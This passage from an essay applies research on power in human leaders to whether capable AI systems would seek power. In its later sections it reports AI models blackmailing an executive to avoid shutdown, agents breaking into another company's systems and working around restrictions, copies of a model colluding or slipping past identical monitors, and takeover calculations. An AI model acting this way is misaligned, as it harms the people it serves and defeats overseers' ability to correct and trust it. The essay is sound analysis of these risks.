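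The group's goodwill is a poor guide when results are slow to appear. Staff may take years to learn that a popular investment was a mistake, and by then they may have admired the leader who approved it for most of that leader's career.

### Whether power changes people

These experiments suggest that leaders act on motives they already had. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* applies this idea to power in general. In one experiment it describes, people who felt powerful were more likely to move or unplug an annoying fan blowing on them. In another, researchers put one student in each pair in charge, and the leaders expressed their real opinions more than the subordinates did.

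But circumstances can override personality even in powerful people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality* describes research by Guinote, Weick and Cai in which the environment led powerful people to act either in line with their dispositions or against them. The effect of a rival group on dominance-motivated leaders is one example.

Much of the evidence on how power affects people comes from a weak method. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (2026), for example, researchers asked some participants to write about 200 words on a time when they had control over others, and the rest on a time when someone controlled them. Writing about having control may make people feel powerful for a few minutes, but it doesn't give them control over anyone. Participants in many experiments on power may also have behaved as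 they thought the researchers expected, according to *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review by Sturm and Antonakis. Research outside the laboratory has a different problem, since corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. *Redefining power in social psychology* (2025) also says that experiments have lacked a validated measure of the experience of gaining or losing power, and presents a new one.

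Antonakis and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving leaders real control over money. In their experiments (described in PsyPost's *Power can corrupt even the honest, study finds*, 2014), leaders decided how much they and their followers would receive, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. People who had scored low on honesty behaved more selfishly at first, but over time honest people also came to act selfishly. This suggests that power does more than reveal existing motives, since otherwise the honest leaders should have continued to treat their followers better.

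Maner and Mead's secure leaders behaved well, which seems to conflict with this result, but they had nothing to gain by sidelining a skilled member, while Antonakis's leaders earned money by being selfish. A secure position removes the motive to sabotage rivals but not the temptation to take more than a fair share.

*Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2023) used data on 2,683 leaders and 33,663 other people from a long-running German survey. Years before they became leaders, future leaders were already more extraverted, conscientious, emotionally stable, trusting and willing to take risks than others. As the new job approached, they became still more extraverted and willing to take risks. After they started, both traits declined, as did conscientiousness, while self-esteem rose.

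The decline in conscientiousness is the survey's best evidence that people become less useful after promotion, but it is weak. Promoted employees in other research became slightly more conscientious, and how organised people are is a poor guide to how they treat subordinates. Some of the decline may also be a return to normal after a period of trying to impress. Still, the study's results match those of Antonakis's experiments in that people differed before they gained power and some of them changed afterwards.

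Bad behaviour can also begin before someone has any power. Case, Mead and Maner put some people in groups that had no leader yet but might choose one during the session. Dominance-motivated members spread negative gossip, disrupted communication and supported an unstable hierarchy, although the experimenters had said that a stable one would work better. They did not do this in groups where nobody could rise or fall. The experimenters had designed the task so that some disorder seemed to help a person rise. The study therefore shows what these people will do when disruption helps them rise, but it does not measure how often disruption helps.

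People with little power can also do harm. *Low Power and High Psychopathy* (2025), a study of aggression between partners, calls that combination toxic for psychological aggression. Taking power away from a callous person may therefore make them behave worse if the relationship continues.

### Checks that work and checks that backfire

The risk of losing their position can make leaders perform better or sabotage their subordinates, depending on how they might lose it. Suppose a manager must decide whether to give a talented subordinate an important project. Doing so raises the chance that the subordinate will replace the manager from 10% to 30%, but lowers the chance that the company will dismiss the manager for poor results from 40% to 10%. The total risk falls from 50% to 40%, so the manager is safer giving the subordinate the project. If the company pays less attention to results, and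 the chance of dismissal falls only from 15% to 10%, the total risk rises from 25% to 40%, and the manager is safer giving the project to someone mediocre.

Maner's advice in the Kellogg Insight article is consistent with this. He suggests making leaders' job security depend on how well the group does, and alternating two or three years of security with times when the organisation can change leaders. A secure period gives a manager less reason to fear a talented subordinate, while the later review limits how long a selfish or incompetent manager can stay. The experiments described here did not test this schedule, and the leaders in them who were told their position was secure had that security for only one session.

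Maner also suggests that leaders would behave better if their decisions were public. Public decisions should restrain a leader who would otherwise isolate a rival unnoticed, but they also make leaders who want approval more likely to choose a popular option that is wrong. Groups could reduce this problem by letting leaders decide in private and later publishing the results and the reasons for each decision.

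Competition with another group stopped the sabotage in the experiments, but leaders can exploit such rivalry. In *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (2013), participants in a group game could pay to make threats to the group look larger than they were. People in privileged positions spent a larger share of their money on this. Exaggerating helped those who did it compete for position, though it put the group at risk. An outside rival is therefore a safer check on leaders when followers can find out for themselves how dangerous the rival is.

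Resisting a leader who stays in office can also backfire. *Follower Ostracism and Micromanagement Leadership* (2025) argues that when followers avoid a leader or exclude them from discussions, the leader feels less powerful and may respond by micromanaging. Taking away a leader's power to punish has drawbacks too, since Chen and colleagues (2021) found that dominant leaders who have this power can sometimes benefit their groups. It may be better to limit leaders' ability to pass losses on to others. *Perilous and Unaccountable* links dominance to choices that serve the decision-maker while other people bear most of the risk, such as hedge fund managers' reckless investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

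Followers' freedom to leave has the strongest theoretical case, because it limits what leaders can demand, whatever their motives. But it works only if the leader loses something when people go. An insecure manager may be glad when the most talented person in the team resigns, as the leaders who sent the skilled member away would have been. A manager whose pay or position depends on the team's results would lose from the same resignation, and so has a reason to make staying worthwhile.

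## What the human evidence suggests about capable AI systems

Research on human rank bears on a dispute about whether very capable AI systems would try to take control from people. Some researchers who doubt that they would argue that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, which AI systems have not gone through. Another hopeful argument is that an AI system might want influence but would mostly get it by being useful, as capable people do. A flaw in one of these arguments does not weaken the other.

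### Whether AI would have a drive to dominate

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors used intelligence to reach high rank. In their view, intelligence is only the ability to pursue a goal, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems did not come about that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

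LeCun and Zador also point to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males frequently fight for dominance. If the two sexes are about equally intelligent, something other than intelligence must explain the difference.

Athletes whose teammates thought them clever were no more dominant than the rest, which supports the article's view that ability and intimidation are separate. To support this view, the article also links dominance-seeking to testosterone, but the evidence for that link in people is weak. It also claims that people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but leaders are on average slightly more intelligent than other people.

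LeCun has kept his view as AI has improved. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a future in which machines match people in every domain, which LeCun considers certain. He compares AI systems to a staff of research assistants who may be smarter than the scientist in charge, and says that "we will still be their boss." In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear because AI improves gradually in many separate fields. These two arguments are about how capable AI is and how fast it improves, so they would hold even if AI systems did want to dominate.

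A system could also seek power without having evolved. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of threats, flattery and bargaining, and they may pick up these habits. A system may also seek power because it helps with some other goal, which researchers call instrumental power-seeking.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three sets of conditions for an AI system to seek power. First, the system has to act on plans, and the plans it considers have to include gaining power. Second, it has to choose plans by how well they lead to some outcome, and that outcome has to be far enough ahead for the power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to acquire extra computing power, whereas one told to help a company grow over five years has plenty. Third, the system has to rate seeking power above its other options. Carlsmith thinks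 existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions in the first two sets, because developers want agents that can carry out long, complicated tasks. He is much less sure about the third.

None of these conditions mentions rank. A system could meet them all and have no interest in whether anyone feared or admired it.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents in such incidents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed the leaky enclosures that should have contained them. If he is right, the agents had no drive to dominate, which fits his view of what AI systems want, but lacking that drive did not stop them from breaking into another organisation's systems.

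### The argument from usefulness

Someone who accepts that AI systems might seek power for instrumental reasons can still hope that they would seek it in a harmless way. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system with long-term goals may want influence over people, because influence helps with most goals.
2. It can get influence by making people afraid or by being useful to them.
3. Capable people usually gain more influence by being useful than by coercion.
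4. The conditions that make this true of people will also hold for capable AI systems.
5. Capable AI systems that want influence will therefore mostly seek it by being useful.

The human evidence supports the third premise, within limits. Graduates' power at work was linked more to competence than to aggression, but most of these graduates could leave a job they disliked. The evidence also suggests that people can gain rank by seeming useful as well as by being useful.

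Even if every premise is true, "mostly" allows for exceptions. One domineering student in a group of five can spoil a project for the other four. If one AI system in a thousand seized power when it could, and that one ran a country's electricity grid, the good behaviour of the other 999 would do little to limit the harm.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Carlsmith's framework for analysing incentives helps test it by separating the factors that could make an agent prefer cooperation.

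### When taking power pays

Carlsmith compares an agent's best "rogue" option, gaining power in ways nobody intended, with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a roughly even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million, but she has to lie and steal to get it and then live abroad under a false identity. If she fails, she may go to prison.

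Let A be the value of what the agent gains by succeeding, I how much it dislikes what it must do on the way, F the cost of failing, and p the chance of success. If S is the value of carrying on as normal, going rogue is worthwhile when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Suppose the employee values life abroad with the money at 60 points and her present life at 20. Having to lie and steal would reduce the value of success by 25 points, to 35, and failure would be worth −50. At even odds, the attempt is worth (0.5 × 35) − (0.5 × 50) = −7.5 points, which is less than the 20 she has now, so she should stay honest. Theft would be the better choice only if her chance of success were above 82%.

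Four features of human life keep most people on the honest side of this inequality. People are roughly equal in strength, so p is low for anyone who tries to dominate everybody else. Groups punish bullies, which makes F high. People need each other's cooperation, so S is high for anyone who stays on good terms with others. Most people also want approval, which makes I high. Each of these could differ for an AI system, and how they differ may depend on how capable the system is and whether there is one or thousands.

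### Strength and punishment

People can restrain a single AI system of roughly human ability more easily than they can restrain each other. They can shut it down, modify it or limit what it can access. An engineer can stop it remotely, without the risk of a fight that human groups often face when they restrain a bully.

Many copies of the same system could be harder to restrain. Human rebels and conspirators have to find allies, and each has to be fairly sure that the others will act. Carlsmith points out that copies of one model are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals, though each copy could instead seek power for itself, like clones of a selfish person. Developers can monitor messages between copies, but the copies may need few, because one can often predict what another will do by working out what it would do itself in the same position.

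Copies of an AI system monitor each other poorly because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five monitoring systems each have a 10% chance of letting a dangerous action through. All five will let it through once in 100,000 attempts if they fail independently, but once in ten if they are copies that always decide alike.

Punishment also works differently on copies. Shutting down one copy may do little to deter a system, because the other copies will keep pursuing its goals. But developers who catch one copy misbehaving can retrain or withdraw all of them, whereas punishing one human bully does not reform the rest. Whether the risk of discovery deters copies more or less than it deters humans depends on how quickly people notice misbehavior and respond.

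The inequality becomes much simpler for a system far more capable than people. Carlsmith considers one that could take over the world easily and by many different methods. Its chance of success is close to 1, so it hardly matters how bad failure would be. It can also choose a method that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, which brings I close to zero. The inequality then depends only on whether having the power is better than not having it. In the same position, the employee would compare 60 with 20, and she would take the money even if it were worth only 21.

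Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and people could use them to improve security and watch the newer one. If LeCun is right that progress is gradual, one system is less likely to get far ahead of all the others. Even then, people who depend on powerful AI systems to keep other powerful AI systems in check would be in trouble if those systems cooperated with each other, or if each separately stopped following instructions.

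### What an AI system gains from cooperating

An agent that is already doing well without power has less reason to take it. Barnett (2024) builds on this idea in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects that some AI agents will have their own goals before any can overpower humanity. At that stage, people could shut down or modify any agent that revealed such goals, so agents would have a reason to hide them. Barnett proposes granting AI agents some legal freedoms, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they can pursue their goals openly.

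Barnett's example is an AI system of roughly human ability whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or commits fraud, it risks imprisonment or deactivation, which would stop it from making paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can earn money and buy paperclips or the means to make them. Legal freedom raises S and also makes punishment worse for the system, because it now has something to lose. Barnett adds that such rights would complement technical controls rather than replace them, and that they would not work on a system that valued theft for its own sake.

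The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that this moves the line between permitted and forbidden behaviour without removing the reason to cross it. A paperclip maker can make more paperclips if it is allowed to own property, and more still if it can also get away with harming people who stand in its way. Byrnes thinks people who argue from human cooperation forget that most humans never seriously look for profitable crimes.

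Byrnes imagines an AI system tied to a contract that people are managing badly. The system could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. If it starts with 100 and loses everything when caught, starting the pandemic would leave it with an average of 0.6 × 200 = 120, compared with 100 for behaving well. Behaving well would give the higher average only if the chance of being caught exceeded 50%.

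Barnett had appealed to the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails, not simply because their values differ. Both sides could avoid the damage of fighting by agreeing on a settlement. Byrnes answers that in his example the settlement would be extortion, since people would be paying the system not to release a disease. A system that could attack in secret might be unable to threaten the attack in public. And if people paid once, the same system or another could return with a larger demand. These objections are strong where a system can do great harm without being traced, but weaker for ordinary theft and fraud, where courts and audits already make honesty the better choice for most people who would otherwise be tempted.

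Gains from trade matter less as AI systems need people less. Suppose a person makes 100 paperclips a day in a workshop, for a wage worth 40 paperclips. A paperclip-making AI gains 60 a day by employing that person. If the AI later builds machines that could make 10,000 a day on the same site, that gain is no longer a reason to leave the person there. Only the law, the risk that an attempt to take the workshop would fail, or the AI's own reluctance to take it would then protect the person's claim.

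Many copies of an AI system could become able to manage without people sooner than a single system could, because they could supply each other with the skills and labour that one on its own has to get from people. Barnett's case is therefore most convincing for the systems he mainly had in mind, which are capable enough to have their own plans but still need human partners. What he argues for could still be valuable at that stage, when people would learn most from systems that did not hide their goals.

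### The wish for approval

Fear of punishment is only part of why people behave well. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes argues that the human brain has an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes us feel good when someone we are dealing with feels good about us. The feeling spreads to times when nobody is present, so we take pride in acting as our friends and idols would want. According to Byrnes, this is why people seek credit and status, follow norms when alone, and punish others who break them.

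When a reader asked why people with sociopathy still seek rank, Byrnes replied that prestige-seeking comes mainly from Approval Reward and is weak in the most typical sociopaths. He thinks dominance-seeking comes mainly from a separate social drive, which can be strong in them. This resembles the finding that people with a strong prestige motive care more about relationships than people with a strong dominance motive do. Byrnes adds that a person can seek prestige as a means to something else. Such a person would behave much like someone who truly wanted respect, until there was an easier way to get what they wanted.

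Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people are motivated from within to follow and enforce norms. This is a rough guess, but the argument depends only on their being a large majority. Laws and institutions work because most police officers, judges and tax inspectors would refuse a bribe even if they could safely take it, and so can deal with the few who would accept. If nearly everyone, including the people meant to enforce the rules, constantly looked for profitable ways to break them, even a well-designed constitution would fail.

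Whether AI systems will have anything like this motivation depends on how developers build them. Byrnes expects systems trained mainly through trial and error with rewards to lack it unless programmers deliberately put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models already show some approval-seeking behaviour because they imitate people. Optimists find this encouraging, while pessimists think the behaviour is shallow and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes does not take a side, because he doubts that language models can go far beyond existing human knowledge. That doubt has become harder to defend, and even LeCun, who shares much of it, made an exception for mathematics and software when he spoke in Seoul. The behaviour of language models therefore matters more to the question than Byrnes allows.

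A wish for approval might also fail when one side becomes much more powerful. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes stages a debate about this between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people are honest partly because they can imagine being caught in a lie. A system far cleverer than everyone around it could tell lies that nobody would ever discover, so that thought would no longer restrain it. A powerful system that wanted people to admire it might also find it easier to alter their minds than to deserve their admiration.

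The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest for its own sake. They can care how they would look to a fictional character or a religious figure, who will never catch them and can't be manipulated. The pessimist also says that people with unchecked power start to behave badly, and the optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore for three decades and stayed fairly sane and humble.

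Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. Experiments on human leaders suggest similar caution, because even honest leaders became more selfish over time when they controlled how money was divided, although their followers were people much like themselves. No experiment has given anyone the kind of advantage that a far more capable AI system might have, so the human evidence cannot show how well a wish for approval would last under such an imbalance.

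An AI system may deal mostly with copies of itself, a situation that research on human status does not address. It would then matter whose approval the system wants, because one that wanted the approval of its copies could follow their norms faithfully while ignoring those of people.

### Acting without anyone's consent

The second premise of the argument from usefulness is that an agent gets influence either by being feared or by being useful. This is a reasonable simplification for people, because they need the cooperation of others and can get it through dominance or prestige. For example, a dictator needs soldiers, a gang boss needs enforcers and a scientist needs colleagues.

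An agent that can do something by itself needs neither dominance nor prestige to do it. Suppose an AI system needs more computing power for its task. It could show the administrator that the project deserves it, threaten the administrator, or find a password and take the computing power. If the password works, the system doesn't need the administrator's respect or fear. It has gained power without gaining rank, and the administrator may not know.

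Some people, such as burglars and embezzlers, get what they want without others' agreement, but only on a limited scale. One person can steal only so much alone, and has to deal with other people again the next day. AI systems could do far more without help, because so much of the economy already runs on software. The comparison between dominance and prestige is therefore most informative about AI systems that still need people's agreement.

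### How language models behave so far

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tested whether models defer to each other according to status. The design comes from a 1972 experiment in which pairs of American airmen judged whether patterns contained more black or more white. The experimenters told each airman that his partner had a different military rank, and airmen who believed their partner outranked them changed their answers more often.

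In Barkett's version, two instances of a language model each read the same film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and others matched it with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials.

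| Pair | Assigned roles | How often the first model deferred | How often the second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
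| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The assigned roles affected how often a model deferred. When two copies of the same model were paired, the "junior trainee" deferred more than twice as often as the "senior expert". GPT-4.1-nano, when paired with a weaker partner, deferred about half as often in the senior role as when the two had equal roles.

Barkett also concludes that models respond more to real differences in ability than to status, because the weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, deferred often regardless of its role. The stronger model's behavior does not fit this explanation. When the two had equal status, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one almost as often as the reverse. It also deferred to the weaker model far more often (75.7%) than to a copy of itself (42.5%), but if it were responding to ability, it would have deferred more to its copy.

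A simpler explanation is that copies of the same model often start with the same rating. A model that already agrees with its partner cannot move closer, so it cannot count as deferring. Different models probably disagree more often and so have more chances to defer. To separate this effect from respect for ability, a researcher would have to compare only trials in which the two initial ratings differed by the same amount.

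The effect of roles also looks more like obedience than respect. In a pilot whose role descriptions mentioned credentials and expertise, the gap between the two copies was only 6 percentage points, which could be chance. It rose to 35 points in the full experiment, after Barkett rewrote the prompts to specify whose judgement should take precedence. Barkett accepts that the models were probably following an instruction. The senior model's influence was closer to the authority of a formal position than to dominance or prestige, since it had neither frightened its partner nor shown it any skill.

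The experiment provides even less evidence about whether models seek status. Neither model had a goal that higher status would help it achieve, and neither could raise its status. Both models are also much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The most practical result is that the senior role made GPT-4.1-nano less likely to revise its opinion, although it had learned nothing new about the film review. An organisation that puts one AI agent in charge of others may therefore lose some of what the others could contribute.

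Tests of blackmail address coercion more directly. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where a model could read emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair without being told to, which is evidence against the idea that a system with no evolutionary history will never coerce. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The test shows that models may use a threat when little else would work, but it doesn't establish that they prefer threats to being useful.

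A better test of strategy would let a model reach the same goal by persuading or helping a colleague, or by threatening them. Researchers could then vary the threat's chance of success, the penalty for making it, and whether the model expects to work with the colleague again. If the model switched to threats whenever the penalty was low, its earlier helpfulness would have depended on its circumstances. Continued helpfulness even when threats were certain to work and carried no penalty would be evidence of something like a wish for approval, or of an aversion to coercion.

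Other incidents involved no coercion. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without frightening or impressing anyone there, and in October Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions. Such conduct shows that some models treat a restriction as an obstacle to their task, but it does not show that they want influence. A more capable model could get past more restrictions.

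### Influence gained by being useful

Even if the argument from usefulness is right, and capable AI systems gain influence only by helping people, people could still end up with little control.

Being useful can be a step towards taking power. Organisations give a helpful AI system access to more accounts, data and decisions, all of which raise its chance of success if it ever stopped cooperating. Byrnes warns that a ruthless system that fears getting caught will wait until it has a very good plan. Until then, it would behave much like a trustworthy one. People often learn what human leaders are like only after promoting them, but they can usually limit the damage by promoting them one step at a time. It makes sense to extend an AI system's access gradually too, provided that somebody can still take it away.

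People could also lose control to a system that has no plan to take it. LeCun expects humans to remain in charge because they will tell AI systems what to work on, but a boss who cannot judge the work has less influence than their position implies. Suppose a hospital director asks an AI system each year for the three best ways to spend the next year's budget, and always chooses one of them. The director makes the final decision, but the system has already ruled out every other option. Prestigious people have this kind of influence over their followers, and often deserve it. The influence becomes a problem when the director can no longer tell whether the system's advice is good enough to justify it.

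Followers' freedom to leave does much to keep human leaders useful, and dependence also weakens that freedom. A firm that replaced its 20 analysts with an AI system could rehire them within a month during the first year if the system's forecasts were poor. If, after ten years, the analysts had retired and nobody had trained successors, switching might take two years. The firm would then put up with much worse service than it would have accepted at the start. Whoever controls the system could use this dependence to raise prices or demand more access, so the company that supplies the system may be the one that gains.

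Another problem is that training may reward seeming helpful rather than being helpful. LeCun describes a common method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters can reward only what they notice. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an admission of ignorance scores 0.3, and a wrong answer scores −1 if the rater spots the error and 1 if not. If raters spot a quarter of the errors, a confident guess that is always wrong still averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points, so training would favour bluffing over admitting ignorance. Raters would have to spot more than 35% of the errors before admitting ignorance scored higher.

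Byrnes similarly suspects that an AI system that wants human approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest immediately affects how people respond. Overconfident people also benefit from this weakness in human judgement, since others judge them by how they come across. But an AI system that bluffs could mislead millions of users at once, rather than one group at a time as a human bluffer does.

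How serious this is depends on the task. LeCun notes that people can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so developers can train models on whether the answer works instead of whether somebody liked it. In such fields an AI system can earn deference much as a Hadza hunter does, through results that others can see. Advice about company strategy, public policy or how to raise a child is much harder to check, and its results may take years to appear. People who trust a system because it writes good software may extend that trust to these questions, just as the villagers in Fiji were readier to ask their best yam growers about fishing.
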